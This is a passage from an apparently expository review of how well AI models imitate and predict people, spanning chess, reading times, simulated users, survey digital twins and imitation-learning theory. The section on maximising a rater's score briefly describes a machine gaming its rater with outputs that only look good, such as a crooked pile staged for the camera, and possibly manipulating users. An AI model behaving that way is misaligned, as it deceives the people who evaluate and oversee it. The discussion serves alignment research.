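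The predicted probabilities also improved. With 2,500 games, perplexity fell from 4.53 for Maia-2 to 4.19, equivalent to log loss falling from 1.51 to 1.43. By this measure, the personal information removed about 5% of the uncertainty left after accounting for rating.

### Style vectors for thousands of players

In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) modelled 47,864 chess players at once, using 244 million games. They added 32 shared sets of small adjustments to a single network. Each player has a "style vector" of 256 numbers that determines how strongly to apply each set in different parts of the network. Fitting took about 12 seconds of computing per player, compared with about 20 minutes for a separate network, and accuracy was less than a percentage point lower.

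To identify someone, the researchers fit a new style vector to 100 of that person's games and look for the most similar stored vector. This identified the right player out of 47,864 in 94.4% of cases. Accuracy at predicting individual moves rose only from 54.4% with the shared network to 59.0% with style vectors. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 69% across players.

Individual habits account for only part of the 4.6-point gain. The shared network receives the board but no ratings, so a style vector also reflects the player's strength. When Omi and colleagues moved a weaker player's vector gradually toward a stronger player's, the simulated player won more games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' comparison isolates habits better because it used the version of Maia closest to each player's rating.

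### Elite players

McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that their first personal models of grandmasters brought smaller gains than their models of amateurs. They suggested this was because the best players usually choose nearly optimal moves, which ordinary chess engines already predict well.

In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of ten grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand, from collections of about 1,200 to 11,000 games. Training on a grandmaster's games raised average accuracy in predicting that player's moves from 46.3% to 48.3%. Models of the other nine grandmasters averaged 46.6% on the same games, so most of the gain was specific to the person. Because the gain is similar to that for amateurs with a few thousand games, a shortage of data could explain much of the difference between elite players and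 the 400 amateurs.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, fitted a list of numbers in Maia-2 to each of 16 elite players, which raised accuracy by only half a point, to 45.5%. They argued that top-move accuracy is a poor measure of style because it treats a single recorded move as the only right answer, even when the player might well have chosen another. They compared distributions instead, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If M is the average of two distributions P and Q, this is

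½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) is the KL divergence from P to M. The result doesn't depend on which distribution comes first. With logarithms to base 2, it is always between 0, for identical distributions, and 1, for distributions that don't overlap.

Because most positions occur only once, Sogliuzzo and colleagues mapped each move, with the board before and after it, to a point in two dimensions. They divided the map into 225 cells and compared how often the player's and the model's moves fell into each. Adding search to the model reduced the divergence between the two distributions from 0.141 to 0.101, suggesting a closer match to the player's style, even though top-move accuracy dropped to 26.3%.

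In the later report *Modeling Player-Specific Behaviors in Elite Chess*, Sogliuzzo found a serious flaw in this measure. An ordinary Maia-2 with no personal information seemed to imitate each player's style when tested on that player's own games. The effect disappeared when all the players were compared in the same positions. The map mostly reflected which openings and pawn structures the players had reached, rather than the moves they chose there.

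Sogliuzzo replaced the map with 154 positions that all 14 players in the new study had reached, and compared how often the player and the model chose each move. More extensive personal training cut the average divergence from 0.41 to 0.20, but raised top-move accuracy only from 44.4% to 45.9%. So a model can get much better at predicting how often a player chooses each move without often changing its first guess. The shared positions come from the opening, however, so this result has little bearing on the rest of the game.

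The two studies also got different results from search. In the later study, search raised the personal models' accuracy to 49.1%, with half as many simulations as in the earlier study but otherwise similar settings. This fits the earlier evidence that a restrained search helps to predict strong players, so the drop to 26.3% probably had more to do with that program than with search in general.

### Predicting that a blunder will come

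A model may be able to predict that a player is likely to make a mistake without being able to predict which wrong move they will play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this separately in the original Maia study. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's probability of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They calculated that probability from Stockfish's evaluation of the position, using how often players with that evaluation had won.

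The training data contained 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves from Lichess games. The test data contained 9 million of each, so guessing would be right half the time. Some models received only the board. Others also received what the researchers called metadata, which included the players' ratings, the share of time each had left and Stockfish's evaluation:

| Model | Board only | Board and metadata |
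|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a combination of many decision trees) | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Simple neural network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Neural network similar to Maia's | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The random forest did better than the other standard methods the researchers tried, but it learned from only 3 million moves, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison. The specialised networks were far better at detecting blunders than the models that predict moves.

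The network was 71.7% accurate on a balanced test, but the share of its blunder warnings that would be correct in real games depends on how common blunders are. If it is equally accurate on blunders and other moves, about 58% of its warnings would be right when 35% of moves are blunders, and about 22% when 10% are.

The board raises the network's accuracy from 50% to 67.7%, and the metadata adds another four points. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) had compared these influences more directly in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. They studied endgames with so few pieces that computers have solved them completely, so they could identify errors with certainty. The difficulty of the position predicted errors much better than the player's skill or the time available. One simple measure of difficulty was the share of legal moves that would be blunders.

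Predictions are more accurate for groups than for individuals. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took positions that had occurred more than ten times and had networks predict whether over 10% of the players who faced them had blundered. The best network was right 76.9% of the time using only the board, compared with 67.7% for individual blunders. They suggest that grouping decisions reduces noise. However, the two tests aren't directly comparable, because common positions come almost entirely from the beginning and end of the game.

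### Predicting which blunder

All the models in the Maia study, including Maia, tended to predict human moves less accurately as the moves got worse. Maia still predicted blunders better than the versions of Leela did.

Even a perfect model of a player could predict good moves more accurately than mistakes. Suppose a player finds the best move half the time and otherwise makes one of five blunders, each with a probability of 10%. The model ranks the best move first, so its top prediction is right whenever the player finds that move and wrong whenever the player blunders. Yet it correctly gives a 50% chance of a blunder. There are usually more ways to play badly than to play well, so any particular mistake is hard to predict.

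Some of these mistakes are predictable from the player's past games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that personal models were more accurate than Maia for moves of every quality, including serious blunders. When a personal model and Maia gave very different probabilities to the move a person played, the personal model's was usually higher. The researchers suggest using blunders for training when the personal model gives them a much higher probability than Maia does, because these are mistakes that the player tends to make and others of similar strength tend to avoid.

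## Predicting people outside board games

Outside board games, researchers have tested predictions of how long people look at each word they read, what they type to a chatbot, how they answer surveys, what they choose in experiments and which mistakes students make. The gap between doing a task well and predicting people appears in all of these areas, but greater ability narrows it in only some.

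### Reading times

People read unexpected words more slowly. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability. Several studies up to 2021 found that the better a model predicted text (the lower its average surprisal, or log loss), the more closely its surprisals tracked human reading times.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite with larger models. They compared 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read stories at their own pace and eye movements from 10 people who read newspaper editorials. Their baseline was a statistical model that predicted reading times from simple facts such as a word's length and position in the sentence. Surprisal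 from the smallest model in each family improved the baseline's predictions most, and surprisal from each larger model improved them less.

The larger models made errors mainly on names, nouns and adjectives, to which they assigned too high a probability. For example, a model trained on thousands of mentions of an obscure politician's full name assigns a high probability to the surname after the first name, but a reader who has never heard of the politician slows down.

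In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), Oh and Schuler traced the effect mainly to the amount of training text. Most models predicted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens, and their predictions got worse with further training. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025), Oh, Zhu and Schuler found the same effect in models trained on text that barely overlapped with the test passages. Some researchers had suspected that the effect arose because the models had already seen those passages during training.

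Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose an explanation based on how fast people read. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, so the brain must start preparing the next eye movement before it has fully worked out what the sentence means. Reading times may therefore depend mostly on simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. Michaelov and Levy tested this with data from 470 readers and ten models, each at many stages of training. In almost all cases, a model's surprisals matched reading times best at the stage when they most resembled the statistics of sequences of one to three words.

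The effect isn't universal. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same text. Larger models predicted reading times better for a detective novel, but the largest did worse on Wikipedia-style passages, and results for news reports were mixed.

The larger models may still contain the relevant information even when they fit poorly. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) reviews evidence, including *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), that surprisals calculated from a network's inner layers can predict reading times better than those from its final layer. The final layer is trained to estimate which word comes next in the text, not how surprised a human reader would be.

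### Assistants as stand-ins for users

Developers often test a chatbot by having a second language model play the user. The second model is usually also an assistant, told to behave like a person. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model called UserLM to predict the user's side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. It receives a short summary of what the user wants and the conversation so far, then writes the user's next message or ends the conversation.

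On conversations from a different collection, the 8-billion-parameter UserLM had a perplexity of 7.4. An assistant built from the same base model had 36.3, and the base model, with no assistant training, had 40.9. So leaving out assistant training isn't enough, and most of the improvement came from learning from real users.

Making a prompted assistant larger didn't reliably make it better at simulating a user. GPT-4o did better than the smaller GPT-4o mini on three of six measures, including varied wording, but worse on the other three, including sticking to the user's original request. The 8-billion-parameter version of UserLM beat the 1-billion-parameter version on all six.

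The choice of simulated user also changes how good a chatbot appears. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't have people attempt the same tasks.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and retail customers dealing with an AI agent in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers. An index from 0 to 100 measured how similar groups of customers were in how they wrote, how they reacted to problems, how often the agent succeeded and how they rated it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best model scored 76.0 when compared with people.

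The models simulating people were easier for the agent to serve than real people were. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people but up to 77.8% with simulated ones. About 29% of real people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for real people.

UserLM scored 62.0, below most of the general-purpose models. Its messages contained nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers as people's messages did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think it followed instructions too poorly to play a detailed role. Training on real users therefore helps a model predict similar users, but playing a new role also requires general ability.

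Better instructions haven't closed the gap between simulated and real users. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, as intended, but also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model simulating a person searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Its sessions were still easy to tell from real ones under several prompts, but changing the model's parameters worked much better.

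### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on people's choices in psychology experiments. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the training data contain over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, covering topics such as risk-taking, learning from rewards and moral dilemmas. The data describe each experiment in ordinary language, so one model can predict choices in all of them.

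Centaur predicted individual choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. It was up to 64% accurate, according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent people's choices were.

Many critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it explains anything. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes this point in its title, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step toward a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system can give the same answers as a person by an entirely different process. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, as the University of Bristol reported in *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human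 Mind 'Absurd'*.

An imitator doesn't need to think like a person if it predicts people's choices correctly, including in unfamiliar situations. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* suggests that Centaur can do well without using the task in the intended way. For example, if someone has just chosen the left-hand slot machine six times, a model could predict a seventh left-hand choice without understanding the game. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur's basic limitation is in understanding instructions. A model with either weakness could fail to predict how people change their behaviour when the rules change.

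An independent test suggests that Centaur's advantage is mostly limited to experiments like those it was trained on. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the share of a group that would choose each answer, using 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other tasks. A score of 100 means the predicted shares are exactly right, and 0 means they are no better than giving every answer an equal share. Centaur scored 8.5, while the ordinary assistant version of the same underlying model scored 16.6. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. The test may have put Centaur at a disadvantage, because it was trained to predict one person's next choice from their previous ones, not the answers of a group.

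### Simulating particular people

A simulation of one named person is often called a digital twin. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurate such simulations can be. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played games for money and took part in five psychology experiments, then repeated these tests two weeks later.

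In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received information about a person and predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances. The researchers withheld the person's answers to these questions, and they left out of the test any survey questions that overlapped closely with one another or with the interview:

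| Source of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants' answers | 72.6% |
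| A smaller language model (Qwen3.5-27B) trained on other participants, with the interview and other survey answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographics such as age, race and political party scored only about one point higher than always guessing the most common answer. Detailed personal information added more than 13 points, compared with the 4 to 5 points that chess models gained from thousands of games by the same player. One reason for the larger gain is that survey answers often follow from stable facts about someone's life. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

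The retest figure of 79.5% is a useful comparison, but a perfect model could score well above it, so it isn't a noise ceiling. Suppose someone has an 88% chance of answering "yes" each time they're asked a question. Two of their answers will agree 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 88% of the time. People may also change their minds in two weeks, which would lower the retest figure further. The best simulations may therefore be further from the limit than the table suggests.

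Personal information also improved predictions of personality. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.73 when the predictions used demographics and at 0.86 when they used interviews and surveys. People's own scores, taken two weeks apart, correlated at 0.95.

Interviews and surveys didn't help predict people's choices in games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger or contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on demographics were off by an average of 0.27, and those based on interviews and surveys by 0.29. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so their behaviour was stable enough for better predictions to be possible. The simulated people's choices tended to be closer to the most profitable option than real people's were. Park and colleagues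 suggest that interviews reveal people's values but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

Demographic simulations also failed to capture what was distinctive about each person. They agreed with the person they represented only 61% of the time, but with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time, which replicates an earlier result by Peng and colleagues. Adding interviews and surveys raised agreement with the person to 73% and lowered agreement with the generic simulation to 64%.

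Predictions that are fairly accurate for individuals can still be misleading about a group. In the five psychology experiments, the simulations based on interviews and surveys exaggerated the treatment effects by a median factor of 4.9. For simulations based on demographics alone, the median factor was 8.2.

### Simulating students' mistakes

Language models are still worse at predicting a student's wrong answer than at finding the right one, as they were with the imaginary pupils who had programmed misconceptions. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) measured both abilities in several models. One solved 92.4% of mathematics questions but got 66.3% right when simulating students, while another scored 74.1% and 40.6% on the same tasks. The model that was better at mathematics was also better at simulating students.

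A simulated student should also respond to teaching as a real one would. A pupil who forgets to carry when adding will probably still forget after a teacher tells them to write more neatly. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had seven language models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, play students who had just given a wrong answer because of a misconception. The models then received teacher feedback that addressed the misconception in some cases but not in others. They changed their answers often, and at almost the same rate whatever the feedback was. A tutor tested on such students would seem to succeed even if its explanations were useless.

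### Whether more capable models predict people better

The most controlled evidence comes from *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026), which tested 85 language models of the same design, trained on the same collection of web text. The computing power used to train them varied by a factor of 100. Models trained with more computing power were steadily better at predicting survey answers, choices in psychology experiments, and people's later answers in a study that followed them for decades. Computing power explained at least 85% of the variation in the models' loss on each of the three tasks.

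Hu and colleagues also found that larger models usually predicted group answers better. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but at only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. Broad knowledge therefore seems to help more than skill at solving difficult problems.

Extra reasoning hasn't helped much. *OmniSimulator* (2026) reports little or no consistent gain from switching on the "thinking" mode of Qwen3 models when predicting users' behaviour, and sometimes a loss. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compared 12 models on 30 tests and found that smaller models often did better than larger ones. The table shows how varied the direct comparisons are:

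| Study | Change in the model | What it had to predict | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B to Claude Opus 5.5, neither trained for the task | Individuals' survey answers | 69.0% → 72.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 | Customers' behaviour | 62.1 → 73.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Customers' behaviour | 74.7 → 61.7 |
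| Hu and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extra reasoning | Groups' answers | 40.8 → 39.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | o4-mini, low to high reasoning effort | Groups' answers | 27.8 → 29.0 |
| *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* | GPT-5, minimal to medium reasoning | Security and privacy behaviour | 60.0 → 59.1 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the models learned to do. Ziems and colleagues used base models, which were trained only to predict text written mostly by people. Getting better at this often means learning more about people. Most of the simulated customers were assistant models, which developers train further to be helpful and correct, so a more capable one may simply be better at behaving like an assistant.

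Hu and colleagues measured this effect by comparing 13 base models with their assistant versions. Assistant training raised SimBench scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people gave the same answer, but lowered them where opinion was most evenly divided. The two kinds of training penalise different errors, corresponding to the two directions of KL divergence. A base model is penalised heavily for giving low probability to something people often write, so it learns to cover the whole range of what they write. Assistant training rewards a model for concentrating on the responses that score best, even if many people would answer differently.

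How much scale helps also depends on the kind of behaviour. Ziems and colleagues expect scale alone to bring little improvement on at least a third of the psychology experiments, including ones on choices about risk and games in which the options had related rewards. They picked five experiments where scale had helped least and trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on people's choices. Larger models did significantly better on only one of the five, so a lack of suitable training data probably doesn't explain the other four. People's choices in these experiments depend heavily on shortcuts and individual quirks, which a model doesn't necessarily learn by becoming better at the task.

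How closely general ability tracks prediction accuracy also depends on who is being predicted. General ability explained 60% of the variation between models in predicting Canadians' survey answers, but only 6% for Pakistanis, who appear much less often in the training text. These comparisons may not hold for stronger systems, because apart from Park and colleagues' study, none of them tested models newer than early 2026.

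## What an imitator does when it cannot copy exactly

When an imitator can't reproduce a person's choices exactly, its approximation depends on how its developers measure the difference between its choices and the person's, and some standard measures favour behaviour that nobody would want.

### The block-stacking robot

In his Arbital essay on the copycat, Christiano gives the example of a robot that learns to stack blocks by imitating a person. The person stacks them successfully in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

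The most useful robot would stack the blocks slowly every time. But the person never does that, and failing is the only behaviour the two have in common. The table compares four robots that fail at different rates and otherwise stack the blocks slowly. In every row except the first, a lower number means a closer match:

| Measure | Never fails | Fails 5% of the time | Fails 50% of the time | Always fails |
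|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same as the person in a trial | 0% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 5% |
| KL divergence from robot to person | infinite | infinite | infinite | 3.0 |
| KL divergence from person to robot | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| KL divergence from person to robot, with a 0.1% floor on quick stacking | infinite | 6.51 | 6.40 | 6.36 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
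| Total variation distance | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Total variation distance, counting only whether the blocks end up stacked | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The KL divergence from robot to person is infinite if the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, because the person never does. If the robot always fails, the divergence is the logarithm of 1/0.05, or 3.0 nats.

The divergence from person to robot is infinite for all four robots, because the person usually stacks the blocks quickly and no robot can. This is the direction that corresponds to training on log loss. Neural networks normally avoid infinite losses by giving every option at least a tiny probability. Suppose the robot's model gives quick stacking a probability of 0.1%, though the robot can't actually do it, and gives failure a probability of f. The divergence is then:

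0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.001) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / f)

The first term is the same for every robot, and the second falls as f rises, so always failing is again the best imitation. It beats failing 5% of the time by only 0.15 nats. But training does not favor slow stacking, because the person never stacks slowly in the recorded trials.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a robot that fails with probability f, where f is at least 0.05, it is ½ × (0.95 + (f − 0.05) + (1 − f)). The f terms cancel, leaving 0.95, so a robot that always fails gets the same score as one that stacks the blocks in 95% of trials.

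Christiano wrote that always failing would also make the robot hardest to distinguish from the person. That is true by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but by total variation, a robot that always fails is just as hard to distinguish from the person as one that fails in 5% of trials. In either case, an observer who sees one trial, equally likely to come from the robot or the person, could identify its source 97.5% of the time.

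The ranking changes if the measure counts only whether the blocks end up stacked. Quick and slow stacking are then the same outcome. A robot that fails 5% of the time is a perfect imitation, and one that always fails is the worst of the four. Even under this measure, a robot must knock the pile over on purpose in one trial out of 20 to match the person perfectly. Rewarding it for stacking the blocks would fix that, but then it would no longer be imitating the person.

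A commenter suggested the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Suppose quick stacking is a distance of 1 from slow stacking, and either is 10 from a collapse. The robot that fails 5% of the time then scores 0.95, the one that never fails scores 1.45, and the one that always fails scores 9.5. But someone has to choose these distances, and the commenter acknowledged that some tasks, such as writing answers to questions, may have no good measure of distance.

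All these repairs remove the copycat's main attraction, which was that it would never do anything its user wouldn't. Slow stacking is harmless, but the person never does it. Once some departures from the person's behaviour are acceptable, safety depends on which ones the measure allows. A measure based only on the final pile would allow the robot to knock a cup off the table.

### Whether good prediction is enough

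Michael Cohen, who wrote the defence of imitation learning with Hutter, didn't see why an approximation of ideal prediction would fail to do what people want. Such an imitator would start with many hypotheses about how the person chooses and update the probability of each as it watched, which amounts to reducing the KL divergence from person to imitator. Cohen accepted that it could fail like the robot if it had too few examples or approximated ideal prediction badly. But he thought it would learn every human ability it was capable of learning. He thought that asking it to simply solve the task instead was wishing for a safe general AI.

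An imitator may be able to perform every action the person can, as when the actions are typed words, and still not know which words the person would type. Suppose a person opens a safe with a three-digit code. In 95% of cases they type the right code, and in the other 5% they say they have forgotten it. An imitator that doesn't know the code gets the best log loss by giving "forgotten" a 5% chance and dividing the other 95% equally among the 1,000 possible codes. If it chooses its responses at random with these probabilities, it will type a wrong code about 95% of the time, which the person never does. An imitator that minimised the reverse KL divergence would always say it had forgotten.

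Cohen proposed a design that could avoid many such errors. The machine would hand the decision to a person whenever it expected to learn a lot from their choice, so it would probably ask for the code. The rest of the time, its predictions are guaranteed to be accurate only if one of its hypotheses describes the person correctly. It would also need a lot of help if it often met unfamiliar situations.

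Christiano later explained that the argument against mimicry was mostly about imitating an amplified agent, such as a person working with many AI assistants. The combined system may be so much more capable than the imitator that the imitator cannot copy it exactly. Another participant in the discussion gave more ordinary reasons why an imitator might fall short, including too little training data and training that gets stuck on a poor solution.

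### Maximising a rater's score

Christiano says the most obvious fix is to have the machine maximise a score, even if the goal is still to imitate. A rater could score how well each attempt reproduces the intended behaviour. Suppose quick stacking earns 10 points, slow stacking 8 and a collapse none. A robot that stacks slowly averages 8 points if it never fails and 7.6 if it fails 5% of the time, so it would stack the blocks slowly every time.

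But a machine that maximises a score can learn behaviour that only looks good to the rater, such as making a crooked pile that seems straight from the camera's position. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano wrote that ratings suit weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation suits powerful ones, which can copy people successfully. Real systems are likely to be very strong in some respects and weak in others, so they may be able to manipulate a user without being able to imitate one.

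Christiano later suggested using a KL penalty to limit how far the machine could move from its best attempt at imitation. The chess searches that stay close to predicted human moves work similarly. Christiano's larger concern was that the rater's vulnerabilities would need fixing anyway.

### Meeting halfway

Another repair is to change what the person demonstrates. In the method Christiano calls "meeting halfway", the person does the task in a way that the machine can copy. It works as a game between Hugh, a human, Arthur, the AI in training, and Eva, an AI evaluator:

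1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at the results and guesses which is Hugh's and which is Arthur's.
3. Arthur adjusts its behaviour to pass as Hugh.
4. Hugh adjusts his behaviour to pass as Arthur, but must always complete the task.

In the block example, Eva would soon learn that only Hugh stacks blocks quickly, so Hugh would slow down to 10 seconds. Eva could then identify Arthur whenever the blocks collapsed, because Hugh always completes the task. Arthur could avoid detection only by stacking the blocks slowly, which is what people wanted the robot to do.

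*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. If Eva classifies anyone who collects a star as human, Arthur may waste its time chasing stars and finish with very few points, even if it could score as highly as the human in other ways. Hugh can solve this by ignoring the stars, which forces Eva to find another rule. If Hugh finds it hard to move like an AI, he could direct an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X".

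The method can only teach Arthur to do things in ways that Hugh can do them too. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, training fails because they share no way of moving, even though both could reach the destination. Eva also has to recognise whether an attempt succeeded, and Hugh has to understand which parts of his behaviour distinguish him from Arthur.

Christiano argued that the method is relatively safe because Arthur tries only to pass as Hugh, not to achieve anything in the outside world. If Arthur did something catastrophic and Eva recognised it, Eva would conclude that Hugh hadn't done it, so Arthur has a reason to avoid such actions.

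In the block example, meeting halfway clearly does better than ordinary imitation, because it leads to slow stacking instead of constant failure. Cohen thought that it seemed to offer the worst of both worlds, or at least nothing better than ordinary imitation. It also requires a person to produce new demonstrations to suit the machine. Christiano noted that researchers already do something similar when they choose tasks and demonstrations that existing systems can imitate.

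### How small errors build up

Stacking the blocks counts as one choice in Christiano's example, but most tasks require many, and each can affect later situations. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. If the car drifts slightly to one side, its view of the road is from an angle that never appeared in the recordings. It may then steer worse and drift further.

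Suppose an imitator chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the person encounters, and each step of a task carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, over T steps, such errors can raise the imitator's total penalty above the person's by as much as T² × ε.

The square appears because a longer task provides more chances to make a first mistake and more steps for that mistake to affect. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, an imitator that recovers immediately averages 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps. If the first mistake ruins every later step, it averages 4.9 bad steps in 100. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises this to 18.8, almost four times as many.

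One remedy is to train the imitator on the situations its own mistakes lead to. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell let the imitator act, then ask the person what they would have done in the situations it reached. They add these answers to the data, train again, and repeat this several times.

If ε is now the error rate in the imitator's own situations, the extra cost is at most u × T × ε, where u is the most that one mistake can cost if the person takes over afterwards. If a driver can quickly steer back to the middle of the lane, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the task's length. If one mistake can send the car off a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the remedy may not help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no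 method can avoid growth with the square of the task's length in the worst case, even if it can question the person during training.

More recent work shows that ordinary training on log loss can sometimes avoid this growth. The log losses of the individual steps add up to the log loss of the whole sequence, so training also improves the predicted probabilities of complete sequences. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains that the guarantee then doesn't depend on the number of steps, provided that one of the candidate models describes the person exactly.

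Suppose training chooses among a million candidate models using 10,000 recorded performances, and a judge scores each performance from 0 to 1. With 99% confidence, the imitator's average score will be at most about 0.06 below the person's, whether a performance takes ten steps or 10,000. The quadratic result is consistent with this because it adds up a penalty for every step instead of scoring the performance as a whole. The guarantee relies on the imitator applying what it learns at one step to others. Otherwise, the number of candidate models would grow with the length of the task.

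The guarantee fails when none of the candidate models is exactly right, which is usually the case when an imitator can't copy exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that training on log loss can then choose a model whose error grows with the length of the sequence, even when a much better candidate is available. If the candidates give zero probability to something the person does, the log loss is infinite, as it was for the robot, and the result can be arbitrarily bad. Some changes to the loss help, but any method that adds up separate losses for each step can still produce an error that grows with length. Judging whole sequences avoids this growth in principle. But for one simple family of models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can avoid it fully, assuming a standard cryptography problem is hard.

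An imitator that can't copy exactly has to make some mistakes. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that it has to practise to find out which ones are serious. The paper's example is a humanoid robot that can complete a backflip from the halfway point but can't get to that point, so practising from the middle of a person's backflip doesn't help it. In the paper's simulated movement tasks, imitators improved when they also practised from situations they could reach themselves.

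Errors can grow even faster in physical movement. An imitator can match a person's chess move or word exactly, but its steering angle is nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances naturally die away. The result covers imitators that learn only from demonstrations and respond smoothly and predictably to each situation. Imitators can do better if they are more complex, for example if they commit to a sequence of movements at a time, or if they learn from sufficiently varied demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies.

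### A chess imitator against strong players

A program can predict chess players' moves well and still play much worse than they do. This is true even though chess should be one of the easier tasks for an imitator, because the moves are discrete and the records include what people did after all kinds of mistakes.

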